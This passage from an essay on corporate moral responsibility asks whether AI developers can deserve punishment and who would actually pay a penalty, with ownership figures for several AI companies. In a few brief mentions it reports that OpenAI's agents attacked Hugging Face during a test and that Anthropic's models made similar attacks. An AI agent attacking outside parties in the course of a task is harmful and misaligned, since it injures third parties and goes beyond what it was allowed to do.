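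Piovarchy would presumably blame ImpactCo for this attitude. The same disagreement would arise over an AI company that considered strangers' safety only as a threat to its release schedule. Piovarchy would find the company plainly at fault. Morrison and colleagues would see it as a moral agent behaving badly or, if its rules and culture left no room for anything else, as no moral agent at all. In that second case, nobody could properly blame the most indifferent developer.

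Morrison and colleagues think that a company would not escape punishment by arranging not to be a moral agent. They think courts mostly punish companies to change how the companies and their officers behave, much as people rebuke dogs to train them without supposing that the dogs are guilty. This is a sensible defence of fines, but a retributivist cannot use it, because it does not depend on the company deserving anything.

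The debate continues. In *Corporate Moral Responsibility vs. Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hess (2025) argues that public disputes since the 1950s about what firms owe to the people around them are essentially about moral responsibility. If that is right, an AI company's duty not to endanger strangers is a moral duty like anyone else's, rather than a matter of good corporate citizenship. The argument will not persuade individualists, who deny that a firm can owe anything. French and Pettit give them better reasons to reconsider, at least for a developer that has working procedures, had the evidence and chose to run the test.

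## Why might a company be unable to deserve punishment?

A company may be the wrong kind of thing to punish, even if it has a safety committee, an approval procedure and recorded views that none of its directors share. Philosophers have given several reasons for thinking so, the oldest of which is that a company has no mind of its own that could be guilty.

### Only members have minds

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983) that we blame a person for an act when it came from her, meaning that she formed the intention and carried it out with her own body. On this view, nothing a company does comes from the company in this way. If an AI company runs a dangerous test, an engineer typed the command and a manager told her to. If the test was wrong, it was wrong because of what was in their minds.

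Collectivists answer that a company can have properties that none of its members has, such as a judgment no director shares. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, attributes this argument to the fallacy of division, which assumes that whatever is true of a whole must be true of each part. A choir can sing a chord that no single singer sings, but this doesn't show that anything besides the singers is singing it. Likewise, a board can have a view that no director holds, but this doesn't show that anything besides the directors holds it. The directors may hold it together, in the sense that their votes add up to it.

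Velasquez also argues that individual members are always causally responsible for whatever a company does, and that talk about a company's intentions is always "as if" talk, like saying that water wants to run downhill. Sometimes such talk describes how the company behaves, and sometimes it is a disguised instruction. For example, a board that resolves that the company "intends" to release a model in March is telling the staff what to work towards.

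The claim about causes holds even in the July incident. No OpenAI employee attacked Hugging Face, but employees built the agents and started the test. However, people can cause something without being to blame for it, as the three directors who voted honestly did. Velasquez can reply that in the directors' case nobody was reckless, and the company had a bad procedure. That position is coherent, but it means that a company could keep running tests that its own records showed to be dangerous, and there would be nothing to condemn until some person put the records together.

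The claim that companies lack real intentions is weaker. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees, but it can't respond to reasons for choosing another temperature. If a company has a working safety committee, an engineer can send the committee evidence that an AI system's containment is weak, and the company may then change its plans. If the company still has no real intentions, it must lack something besides the ability to respond to reasons, and the obvious candidate is consciousness.

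### The company or its leaders?

In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Alan Strudler (2023) grants that some groups have minds, because he thinks philosophers would take a very long time to settle the question. He asks instead which people make up the group that did the wrong. In 2000, he and William Laufer defended the view that a corporation could be responsible for what its managers did. Strudler has since renounced that view, but says he has not persuaded Laufer.

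Strudler's main example is Volkswagen, whose managers directed engineers to fit diesel cars with devices that recognized an emissions test and made the engines look cleaner than they were. If the group agent behind the fraud was Volkswagen's management, then blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming the management. Volkswagen can be a further target of blame only if it includes more than its managers, and Strudler thinks the natural candidates are its employees in general. But most of them were installing windshields, cleaning floors or serving lunch, and the managers hid the scheme from them.

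He compares the company to a ship that three pirates have captured. The pirates enslave the crew and agree to sail south. One of them turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. Perhaps the three pirates form a group agent, but the crew are no more a part of it than the prisoners in the brig are.

Someone who thinks the whole company did wrong has to say what ties the floor cleaner to the fraud. Strudler considers three proposals:

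- Philip Pettit says that employees commit themselves to stand by what the company's spokespersons say. But a Volkswagen electrician accepts orders about wiring and has no reason to promise anything more, least of all support for crimes that she knows nothing about.
- Peter French relies on the organization chart and the company's policies. Strudler imagines drawing up a chart that lists himself, the reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that lets him commit crimes, and then painting graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. The chart doesn't make the other two guilty. Nor does employment supply the missing link. If Volkswagen fires Gustav, who trims its trees, and hires him back as a contractor, it would be arbitrary to say that the trimming has stopped being Volkswagen's act.
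- Michael Bratman, a philosopher of shared action, distinguishes a "kernel" of people who make an organization's rules from a "penumbra" who follow them for reasons such as pay. Strudler thinks this describes managers well, since they plan and negotiate with one another. But a worker who installs car seats has no more to do with making the rules than Gustav has.

He also denies that knowing about a wrong is enough. An employee of an arms manufacturer may hate what the firm does and protest against it in her free time, but stay because she needs the money. Perhaps she ought to quit, but she has not authorized the weapons.

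In an AI company with 4,000 employees, the chief executive, the head of research and three or four others might decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The recruiters and accountants might learn about a new model on the same day as the public. Strudler's argument fits these employees very well. If a court found the company reckless, that finding, read literally, would apply to the accountants too.

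The argument fits the researchers less well. They know what the model can do, argue about whether it is ready, and help decide what the company should try next, much like the managers who Strudler agrees might belong to a group agent. Staff at such a company may also have more power than a car worker. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless its board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just fired, and Altman returned within days. Unlike galley slaves, they had a say in who ran the company, but that does not mean they had a say in how it tested its models.

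The group responsible for a reckless test at an AI company might be its leaders and several hundred researchers. Strudler could accept this, because he expects a large firm to contain several group agents, such as one in accounting and one in research. If the company also had a safety team that opposed the test, condemning "the company" would condemn the people who tried to stop the test along with those who ignored them. This illustrates his claim that prosecuting corporations degrades blame.

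One reply to the charge that blaming the company is redundant appeals to turnover among managers. Suppose that everyone who approved the dangerous tests leaves over three years, and that their successors keep the same testing policy, the same release targets and the same habit of ignoring the safety team. It makes sense to say that the company was reckless for three years, although no particular set of managers was reckless for that whole time. Strudler could say that the management is a single group that survives changes in its membership. But a group that outlives its members, and passes its policies and promises on to new ones, is already a lot like what French and Pettit mean by a company. The reply doesn't work for a young developer that the same founders have always run, because calling the company reckless may then add nothing to calling the founders reckless.

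Some lawyers defend corporate punishment as a way to condemn unidentifiable wrongdoers inside a firm. Strudler thinks this makes the message unclear. Taken literally, the verdict condemns only the corporation. If it is meant as shorthand for condemning the individuals, the public has no way to know that, and a prosecutor who explained it would be admitting that the corporation wasn't the real defendant.

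Strudler doesn't want to lose access to the company's money, since a few convicted managers could never pay what Volkswagen paid. He proposes that when managers do wrong in their official roles, the payment may come out of company funds without any finding that the company is guilty. He thinks investors accept this risk when they buy shares, though he says a full defence of the arrangement's fairness would need a separate essay. The proposal works most easily for compensation, because Strudler has in mind the cost of putting wrongs right. Extending it to punitive damages for harm that nobody suffered would take a further argument.

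### Guilt without feelings

Amy Sepinwall, who teaches at the Wharton School, thinks it is a mistake to blame a company even if we know exactly who belongs to it. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* (2021), she argues that we can blame only those who can experience guilt, which requires feelings, and companies have none. She believes that criminal law is meant, at least in part, to make offenders recognize emotionally what they have done, and to give victims and everyone else a place to direct their indignation, but a company cannot take that indignation in.

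On her account, companies can still be penalized. We may punish a human adult only if they are guilty, but a company isn't a moral person, so she thinks it would be enough to show that a penalty was likely to deter. She also suggests hurting the company as an indirect way of reaching its senior managers, who often do deserve blame and whose project the company is. For example, a government could refuse to give it public contracts.

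Many people want companies to be blameworthy because the alternative seems to let them off. Sepinwall (2015), in *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs*, describes this worry and an opposite one, that if companies are moral agents, we may have to grant them moral rights and then legal ones. An AI company judged capable of deserving punishment might reasonably claim such rights. Sepinwall also reports Velasquez's darker worry that people who think too highly of corporations will end up sacrificing their own interests to them. These worries are not evidence about what a company is, and Sepinwall points out that wishing a company could be guilty doesn't make it so.

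Sepinwall's first premise is open to doubt. Some psychopaths seem to feel little or no guilt. If one of them cheats a widow out of her savings, knowing that it will ruin her, most people blame him without first asking whether he is capable of remorse, and courts convict him. Sepinwall could answer that a psychopath is at least conscious, and her 2015 article treats consciousness as a requirement of moral agency. But a conscious man who cannot feel guilt still can't give the response she thinks criminal law is meant to elicit. So either convicting him also fails in its purpose, or eliciting guilt is not essential to blame.

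Another reply is that companies do have feelings. In *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, Rich (2016) argues that a group acts from an emotion when its members' emotions drive its decisions, as when directors vote out of fear. Sepinwall had asked where we could find the corporate heart that swells with compassion, and Rich answers that human hearts don't literally swell either. She borrows an account of group remorse from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A woman who joins a church may feel remorse, as a member, for its past discrimination against gay couples, even though she had no part in it. When members share that feeling and think it is part of their role to reform the group, Rich says the group is remorseful.

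The retort doesn't resolve the difficulty. Human compassion feels like something to the person who has it. In the church, each member feels her own remorse, but it isn't clear that the church itself feels anything more. Still, the church example weakens Sepinwall's practical point. If the people who ran the July tests came to feel that "we" had wronged Hugging Face, and changed how OpenAI tests its models as a result, blaming the company would have achieved much of what she thinks blame is for.

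### Anger with nowhere to go

David Shoemaker was living in New Orleans in 2010 when an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused the largest oil spill in history. He recalls that everyone was angry, and many people boycotted BP's filling stations. BP had sold the stations years before, so the boycott hurt small independent owners. Shoemaker (*Blameworthy but Unblamable*, 2019) thinks the misdirected boycott reflects a paradox in which companies do blameworthy things, yet angry blame directed at a company has no proper target.

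Shoemaker considers a case in which a company made a wrongful decision and no individual, such as the chief executive, is to blame. To work out what angry people want, he looks at what ends their anger. Suppose a friend promised to help you move house and never turned up, then admitted his fault, apologized, paid for the movers and promised to do better. If you later learned that he had faked his regret to win you round, you would probably take back your forgiveness. You wanted remorse, which Shoemaker describes as a painful recognition of what one did, seen from the victim's side. Psychologists have found that sincere remorse is by far the best predictor of forgiveness. A company can admit fault, apologize, pay compensation and promise to do better, but it cannot feel remorse because it cannot feel what it was like for the victim to be let down.

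Shoemaker is responding to Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, who argued in 2017 that a company can have the functional equivalent of guilt. It can judge that it did wrong, attend to what it did, set about changing, and regard all this as the fitting response. On their view, the pain of human guilt matters because it makes us notice our wrongs and change, and a company can do both without pain. Björnsson imagines BP writing to the people it harmed, bringing in independent experts, admitting that it neglected safety, and meeting the victims regularly to review its progress. He asks what more the victims could want if none of this is a public relations exercise. Shoemaker answers that these are all decisions and actions with no feeling behind them, so anyone who doubted BP's sincerity would have nothing further to find out.

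It seems that we can often learn a good deal about whether a company's regret is genuine without learning what anybody felt. The minutes of a board meeting might show that the directors approved an apology on their lawyers' advice and in the same hour voted to change nothing. Or they might show that the directors accepted heavy costs that no outsider would ever hear about. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI and obtained records of this kind, it would have some evidence of whether OpenAI's regret was genuine.

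Shoemaker partly concedes this. He suggests that blame may demand sincerity, and that remorse may be only the human way of showing it. A company might then prove its sincerity with a commitment device, a costly response that starts automatically whenever it does wrong, regardless of the effect on its profits. A fine that the company treats as a cost of doing business wouldn't qualify. An AI company could bind itself to halt the training of its most capable models for six months if one of its agents attacked an outsider. Shoemaker doesn't think existing companies do enough to count, but he adds that we may have an obligation to make them do it.

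Shoemaker resolves the paradox by separating kinds of responsibility. An agent is answerable if it can weigh reasons and so can respond to the question "Why did you do that?" It is accountable if it can also see and feel other people's concerns as those people do. In his view, companies are answerable but not accountable, so outsiders can properly disapprove of them, criticize them and protest against them, but anger is out of place. Some philosophers say that blame is simply protest, which would remove the paradox. Shoemaker disagrees because people can do either without the other. Sister Helen Prejean, a campaigner against the death penalty, protests without blaming anyone when she leads a vigil outside a prison to draw attention to a wrong. And we blame people who love us for moments of weakness, although we have no need to protest that we matter to them.

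Shoemaker's article leaves out criminal and civil liability, which he considers quite different from blame between people, so it can't show that punitive damages against a company are unjustified. But jurors' reasons for awarding damages still matter. If they award a billion dollars out of outrage, they are demanding something that no company can give. But if they mean that the company had the evidence, decided badly and must answer for it, then on Shoemaker's account they have a suitable defendant.

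### Does punishment have to hurt?

Even if the sceptics discussed so far are wrong and a company can be guilty, it might still be impossible to punish. Rich holds both that companies can be guilty and that punishing them might be impossible. She thinks companies make moral judgments, and that courts should sentence them partly according to desert, because a court that treats a company as a profit calculator encourages its staff to think like one. She suspects this is what went wrong at Ford in the 1970s. On the standard account, the company knew that the fuel tank of its Pinto could explode, calculated that paying burn victims would be cheaper than a recall, and left the cars on the road.

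*Corporate Criminals and Punishment Theory* (2016) argues that a court can harm a company but cannot punish it, because punishment involves suffering and a company cannot suffer in the relevant sense. A company has goals and interests, so a court harms it by taking its assets. This harm doesn't require suffering, just as cutting off a tree's water harms the tree without making it suffer.

Without suffering, she argues, a fine is not very different from a tax. Several of her examples concern penalties that fail:

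- A destitute old man commits a minor crime in order to get a bed and three meals a day, and the judge sends him to prison.
- A father makes his daughter mop the floor for hitting another child, and the next day gives the same punishment to his son, who loves mopping.
- A court fines a millionaire $500.
- A state is so weak that the worst it can do to criminals is throw a grain of sand at them.

It is acceptable for a punishment to occasionally fail to make an offender suffer, since a liberal state shouldn't pry into each prisoner's mind to check that he is miserable. But if a penalty can never make a whole class of offenders suffer, as in the state with the sand, the authorities should stop pretending that it is punishment. Rich believes companies are such a class.

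A company does not suffer just because its employees and investors do when it pays a penalty. It gets its knowledge and aims from its members, whose beliefs and votes become its own view. Suffering would have to go the other way, starting with the company and then reaching the members. What the members feel is their own distress, and the state may not hurt innocent people to get at an offender. Rich also considers a judge who punishes the guilty managers and orders the company to keep them in their jobs, so that their misery affects its decisions. She rejects this too, partly because the managers would probably not turn their misery into anything that belonged to the company.

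Rich's opponents say that a penalty can count as punishment even if the offender doesn't feel it. J. D. Mabbott held that it is enough to deprive the offender of something. H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment requires pain "or other consequences normally considered unpleasant", and Rich admits that this wording technically allows punishment that the offender doesn't feel. Bill Wringe argues that the state only has to impose treatment of a kind that people normally find burdensome. Rich replies that harsh treatment would be pointless if the state didn't care whether it hurt, since it would neither deter offenders nor get any message across to them.

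The case for punishing companies depends on a version of the deprivation view on which punishment must set back the offender's aims. Rich's examples fit this version as well as they fit her own view, which requires suffering. Prison gives the old man what he wanted, mopping suits the boy, and a penalty of $500 or a grain of sand doesn't hinder anyone's aims. The two views give different results for a prisoner who loses twenty years, his career and his marriage but accepts it all with perfect calm and doesn't suffer. Rich would have to say that the state tried to punish him and failed. It seems more natural to say that the state punished him severely and he bore it well.

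If so, a court could punish an AI company by blocking what the company is trying to do, for example with an award that forced it to cancel its next large training run. A $400,000 penalty in California's suit would not stop OpenAI from doing anything.

A retributivist may object that the calm prisoner is a poor model for a company. He lost part of a life that mattered to him, whether or not he grieved over it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that only beings with consciousness and desires have interests that deserve protection for their own sake. Sepinwall points out that if we protect a company's interests for the sake of its members, the company has no stake of its own in anything. Blocking its plans may be useful, but it is hard to see how the company could deserve that when nothing matters to it.

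People do say that organizations deserve penalties. When a football league docks points from a club for fielding an ineligible player, rival supporters say the club deserved it without wondering whether it felt the loss. But a points deduction mostly cancels an unfair advantage. An AI company that got ahead by skipping safety tests could deserve, in this limited sense, to lose the time or money it gained. That doesn't justify an award many times larger than the gain, which Weil's formula could easily produce.

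Rich, adapting an idea from Wringe, proposes that courts keep imposing serious losses on guilty companies but think of the message as going to the community, including the company's members. She argues that it would be wrong to use a human offender merely to send a message to other people, but that a company isn't owed the same respect, because people can dissolve a group and form it again, which they can't do with a person. Courts may therefore set higher maximum penalties for companies than desert would allow for a human being. She doesn't want deterrence to take over completely, so a company's sentence should still depend on how blameworthy it was.

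Denying that AI companies can be punished also removes a reason to limit their penalties, an unexpected result for anyone who hoped the denial would protect them. Retributivists limit penalties because making people suffer more than they deserve wrongs them. If a company can't suffer, or isn't a moral subject at all, an excessive award doesn't wrong the company. Any complaint has to come from the human beings who end up paying.

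### How people judge companies

*Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) reports four experiments on how people see companies. Participants thought companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. They were angry at companies that did wrong but had little sympathy for companies that were victims. Their sympathy depended on how much feeling they thought companies had. Senior executives thought companies had more feeling, and so did people who read a description of Google that gave it human traits.

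Anger at companies is common, which Shoemaker would not deny, since his complaint is that such anger can't be satisfied. Tang and Gray (2018), in *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness*, came closer to testing that complaint. They were struck that people seemed dissatisfied with a $1.2 billion fine for Toyota, which had sold cars with defective accelerators. People appeared more satisfied when Valeant, a drug company that had overcharged patients, was fined about a tenth as much and also fired its chief executive. Because two cases are weak evidence, Tang and Gray ran experiments.

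In the first study, 302 people read about a manufacturer and saw a picture of either its headquarters or its chief executive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the company's capacity for feeling at 3.58 if they saw the headquarters and 4.11 if they saw the executive. They rated the executive himself at 5.52, which suggests that they weren't simply confusing him with the company. The picture made no real difference to how well they thought the company could plan and act.

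Later participants read about an electronics firm, Wired Up, that had used child labour. Members of the public punished it with insults on social media and with threats. Participants then rated how satisfied they were with the punishment, again from 1 to 7.

| Participants | What participants saw or read | Satisfaction with the punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Threat showing the headquarters | 2.79 |
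| | Threat showing the chief executive | 3.27 |
| 300 | Threats emailed to all managers and employees at headquarters | 2.73 |
| | Threats emailed to the chief executive alone | 3.13 |
| 301 | Chief executive described as an empty shell | 2.46 |
| | Chief executive with no description | 2.55 |
| | Chief executive described as deeply emotional | 2.94 |

A repeat of the first comparison with 668 people gave the same pattern. The second comparison is the most surprising, because participants were less satisfied when the threats reached more people. Tang and Gray explain the results by arguing that a human face makes a company seem able to feel, so its punishment seems to hurt. Their statistical analysis supports this explanation, although they note that other factors also contribute. Participants may have liked seeing a boss get frightened, and the company may have mattered little.

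The effects are modest, and average satisfaction stayed below the scale's midpoint of 4 in every group. Participants were also judging threats after a deliberate wrong, and nothing in the experiments resembled a court award for a disaster that didn't happen.

In another experiment, 322 people read about a restaurant that had given more than 30 customers food poisoning. They were more willing to forgive the restaurant when its chief executive apologized (4.25) than when the apology came with the restaurant's logo (3.73) or from a server (3.82). The chief executive and the server had the same name and photograph.

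These findings give the sceptics some support. Ordinary people distinguish between a company's intentions and its feelings much as philosophers do, and they find it unsatisfying to punish something that doesn't seem to suffer. Sepinwall and Shoemaker are therefore describing a real feature of how people blame.

The experiments can't settle whether that practice makes sense. A photograph of the chief executive changed how much people thought Wired Up felt, without changing what it can feel. Wording also affects people's judgments. In *The Morality of Organization vs. Organized Members*, Tang, Koval and colleagues ran seven experiments that described the same body either as an organization made up of members or as members who make up an organization. Participants thought the body had more control over bad outcomes, and more responsibility for them, when the organization came first. If reversing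 a phrase can change people's judgments, those judgments can't prove either the collectivist view that companies deserve blame or Sepinwall's view that they don't.

The findings matter more for predicting what juries will do. Knight and Goldstein used a survey experiment to study how the public holds companies to account. They argue that misconduct does less damage to the reputations of companies with complicated, fragmented structures, because people can't work out who acted. An AI company that spread its work over several subsidiaries might benefit from that confusion in court. But it might also have to pay more than a rival with a famous founder, if jurors who couldn't picture anyone suffering kept raising the award until it seemed to hurt.

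## Who would in fact pay if an AI company were punished?

When a jury raises an award until an AI company seems to suffer, it takes money that would otherwise have gone to particular people. Economists use the term incidence, which comes from the study of taxes, for the question of who ends up poorer because of a payment. When a city taxes landlords, they pass part of the tax on to tenants as higher rent, and how much they pass on depends on whether the tenants can move elsewhere. A penalty on a company works similarly.

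### How a penalty reaches people

Shareholders would bear the loss first, because they own whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. If investors learn that a company worth $500 billion will have to pay $1 billion, and nothing else about its future changes, its shares should lose $1 billion in total value, or 0.2%. The loss falls on whoever holds the shares when the news comes out, which may be long before the company pays.

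Who pays also depends on what buyers knew. Suppose a share would be worth $100 without a large verdict and $80 with one, and everyone knows the chance of the verdict is 10%. The share should trade at $98. A buyer who pays $98 loses $18 if the verdict comes, but she got a $2 discount for taking that risk, and the seller lost that $2 by accepting the lower price. If nobody saw the verdict coming, she paid $100 and loses $20, while the person who sold to her the week before loses nothing, even if he was on the board that approved the dangerous test.

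Taxpayers may pay a share too. A US company can usually deduct punitive damages paid to a private plaintiff from its taxable profits. At the federal rate of 21%, a $1 billion award costs a profitable company $790 million and the Treasury $210 million. Companies generally can't deduct fines paid to a government for breaking the law, so the civil penalties in California's suit would not be deductible.

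Customers pay for a company's punishment less often than people expect. A verdict about last year's test doesn't raise the cost of answering the next customer's question, so the most profitable price stays the same. A developer that raised its price anyway would lose business to its rivals. A one-off penalty on one company therefore falls mostly on its owners. But if every developer expects future penalties that grow as it sells more of a risky system, the risk becomes part of the cost of every sale, like electricity, and they can all raise their prices. This is the cost internalization that Weil wants.

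The 1998 US tobacco settlement is a partial precedent. That November, the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits by 46 states. Each company's payments depended on how many cigarettes it sold, and the states passed laws that imposed similar costs on manufacturers outside the deal. The big companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once. Much of the burden therefore fell on smokers, including people whose illnesses the states had sued over.

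Wages also depend on competition for workers. An OpenAI researcher with an offer from Google will not accept a lower salary just because OpenAI lost a lawsuit. Recruiters and office staff have fewer competing offers, so they are more exposed to cuts. But a company that can borrow easily has little reason to cut pay or jobs, because an engineer worth hiring before the verdict is still worth hiring after it. The danger to staff is greatest when the company is short of cash and investors won't supply more. Staff paid partly in shares lose on those shares whatever happens to their salaries.

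Creditors can lose money when the penalty is larger than the company can pay, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Suppose a developer has assets of $30 billion, owes $20 billion to lenders and suppliers, and then loses a case for $81 billion, the price of the gamble in Weil's example. When a US company is liquidated, ordinary creditors are paid before people with punitive awards. If the assets sell for the full $30 billion, the creditors get their $20 billion, the plaintiffs get $10 billion, and the shareholders get nothing. The other $71 billion goes unpaid. But a forced sale may bring in only $15 billion, leaving the creditors $5 billion short and the plaintiffs with nothing. If the company keeps operating under court protection, the parties have more room to bargain over who gets what.

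For AI companies, many of those creditors would be suppliers of computing power. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Broadcom supplies it with equipment, offers it loans to help pay for that equipment, and in November bought about $1 billion of its stock. If a verdict ruined Anthropic, Broadcom could lose money as a supplier, a lender and a shareholder.

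Insurers might pay instead, but this depends on the state. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't allow insurance against punitive damages, because those damages are meant to make the wrongdoer pay. Delaware, where both are incorporated, does allow it. An insurer that paid would try to recover the money through premiums, so some of the cost would reach the owners and customers of other insured companies. The largest risks may be uninsurable anyway. According to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which nonprofits filed against five AI developers in November, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

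### A $1 billion penalty in round numbers

Suppose a hypothetical company must pay a $1 billion penalty. The people who make its decisions own 15% of its shares, other staff own 20%, and outside investors own 65%. This example ignores tax and insurance. In one version, shareholders bear the whole loss. In the other, the company recovers $200 million by cutting bonuses and jobs and $100 million by raising prices.

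| Who pays | Shareholders bear it all | $300 million is passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | $150 million | $105 million |
| Other staff | $200 million | $340 million |
| Outside investors | $650 million | $455 million |
| Customers | $0 | $100 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $1 billion |

In the second version, the staff lose $140 million on their shares and $200 million in pay. If only the decision-makers did anything wrong, the spillover is 85% of the penalty in the first version and almost 90% in the second. Passing the cost on saves the decision-makers $45 million. The spillover would be smaller if some of the staff were also at fault. For example, if researchers who helped to plan the test owned half of the staff's shares, the spillover in the first version would fall to 75%.

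The totals don't show how much each person loses. If there are ten decision-makers and 4,000 other staff, the first version costs each decision-maker $15 million and each of the other staff $50,000 on average. Outside investors lose the most in total, but if they include pension funds with millions of members, each member might lose a few dollars or less.

A fine that lowers a company's share price costs all shareholders the same proportion of their holdings, whether or not they made the decisions being punished. If a company worth $500 billion lost $1 billion in value, every shareholder would lose 0.2%. A decision-maker with shares worth $7.5 billion would still have shares worth $7.485 billion. To make decision-makers lose proportionally more than other shareholders, a court or a board would have to penalize them directly, for instance by taking back bonuses.

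### Who owns the companies, and who controls them

In the illustration, the people who make the decisions own 15% of the company. In real AI companies, control often belongs to people or bodies with a much larger or smaller financial stake.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, and neither company can vote its shares on general matters. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that the seven co-founders together held about $142 billion of a company worth around $1.1 trillion. That is about 13%, close to the 15% in the illustration.

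The founders' power comes from a single special share, not from those shares. A company that the founders own together holds it, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in order to sell shares to the public. The special share carries no right to profits but has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to choose three of the seven directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The people who choose most of Anthropic's board would therefore lose no money if its shares fell. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

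The founders' own loss could be smaller than 13% suggests. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, although the pledges are voluntary and revocable according to the filing, as Sataua (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. If a $1 billion penalty fell entirely on shareholders, the founders' shares would lose about $130 million in value, but if they kept their pledges, about $104 million of that would otherwise have gone to charities. Each founder also sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million, which a later fall in the share price would not reduce.

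The timing of purchases matters at Anthropic as well. The venture capital firm Lightspeed led a funding round in March 2025 that valued the company at $61.5 billion, so even a very large penalty would leave Lightspeed with an enormous profit. Members of the public who bought at $83 in November have no such profit to absorb a loss. But they bought after the July incident at OpenAI, and after Anthropic had disclosed similar attacks by its own models, so the price should already have reflected some of the risk of punishment for such attacks.

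OpenAI is still a private company. When it restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Neowin reported that the Foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. These stakes have since shrunk. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. That alone would have cut the Foundation's stake to just under 23%. Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* described a further $11 billion in November, which would have cut it only slightly more. The Foundation also has rights to receive additional shares, so its eventual stake could be larger.

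A $1 billion loss for OpenAI's shareholders would cost the OpenAI Foundation a little over $220 million. The Foundation is a charity, and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said it would use its stake to pay for its philanthropic work (Fortune, 2025). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The loss would be more than five times that amount but less than 0.2% of what the Foundation owns, so the Foundation would not need to cancel any grants. But a penalty on the scale of Weil's formula, $81 billion, would cost the Foundation about $18 billion.

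The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and has a lot to lose, but its directors don't own its shares, so they can lose more than $220 million of the charity's money without losing any of their own. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the 2025 restructuring didn't give him any. Many researchers do have shares, and could lose more from a verdict than he could.

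Elon Musk has the most to lose if SpaceX is punished. The company owns the AI business that made the chatbot Grok, and it went public in June 2026. Chowdhury (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, reports that he holds 48.4% of the company and more than 82% of the votes. The 48.4% includes options and restricted shares, some of which he will receive only if SpaceX does extraordinarily well, but he would still own well over a third without them. No other frontier AI company comes as close to being controlled by one person who would also pay a large part of any financial penalty. Other shareholders, who may have invested in SpaceX for its rocket business, would pay the rest.

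Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, give their founders extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He is also its chief executive. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together own roughly a tenth of Alphabet and have a little over half of the votes, but neither has held an executive post there since 2019. Sundar Pichai, who runs the company, owns far less than 1%.

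Here is what the controllers would lose if each company's shareholders bore the whole of a $1 billion penalty:

| Company | Who has control | Their share of ownership | Their loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk, with over 82% of the votes | 48.4%, some of it conditional | Up to $484 million |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | About 13% | About $130 million |
| Anthropic | The founders, with 50.1% of general votes, and a trust that elects most directors | Founders about 13%, trust none | Founders about $130 million, trust nothing |
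| Google | Page and Brin, with just over half of the votes | Roughly 10% | Roughly $100 million |
| OpenAI | The Foundation, which appoints all the directors | Just over 22% | Just over $220 million, all from a charity |

The people who control a company may not have made the decision a court wants to punish. Page and Brin could replace Alphabet's directors, but they may know nothing about a particular test of a Google model. The table is a better guide to who could insist on safer testing than to who approved an unsafe test.

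Large investors often own parts of several AI companies, which can offset some of their losses when one is punished. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes these stakes as hedges, since a technology company that falls behind with its own AI can still profit from someone else's. Amazon already owned a large stake in Anthropic when it agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. If a verdict drove customers from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would lose on one holding and gain on the other. Altman has no equity in OpenAI and no reported stake in Anthropic. Many OpenAI employees have most of their wealth in the company, so they are less protected than Amazon.

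### Who has paid in the past

Evidence from earlier cases supports the idea that shareholders pay first, and suggests that they sometimes lose more than the penalty. In *On the Determinants and Importance of Punitive Damage Awards*, Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott (1999) studied how companies' share prices changed when the press reported lawsuits seeking punitive damages. On average, the companies lost more in market value than they eventually paid in awards and settlements. Lawyers' fees and lost customers might explain some of the difference. Karpoff and Lott also found the awards hard to predict, so investors may have feared a worse outcome than the one that followed.

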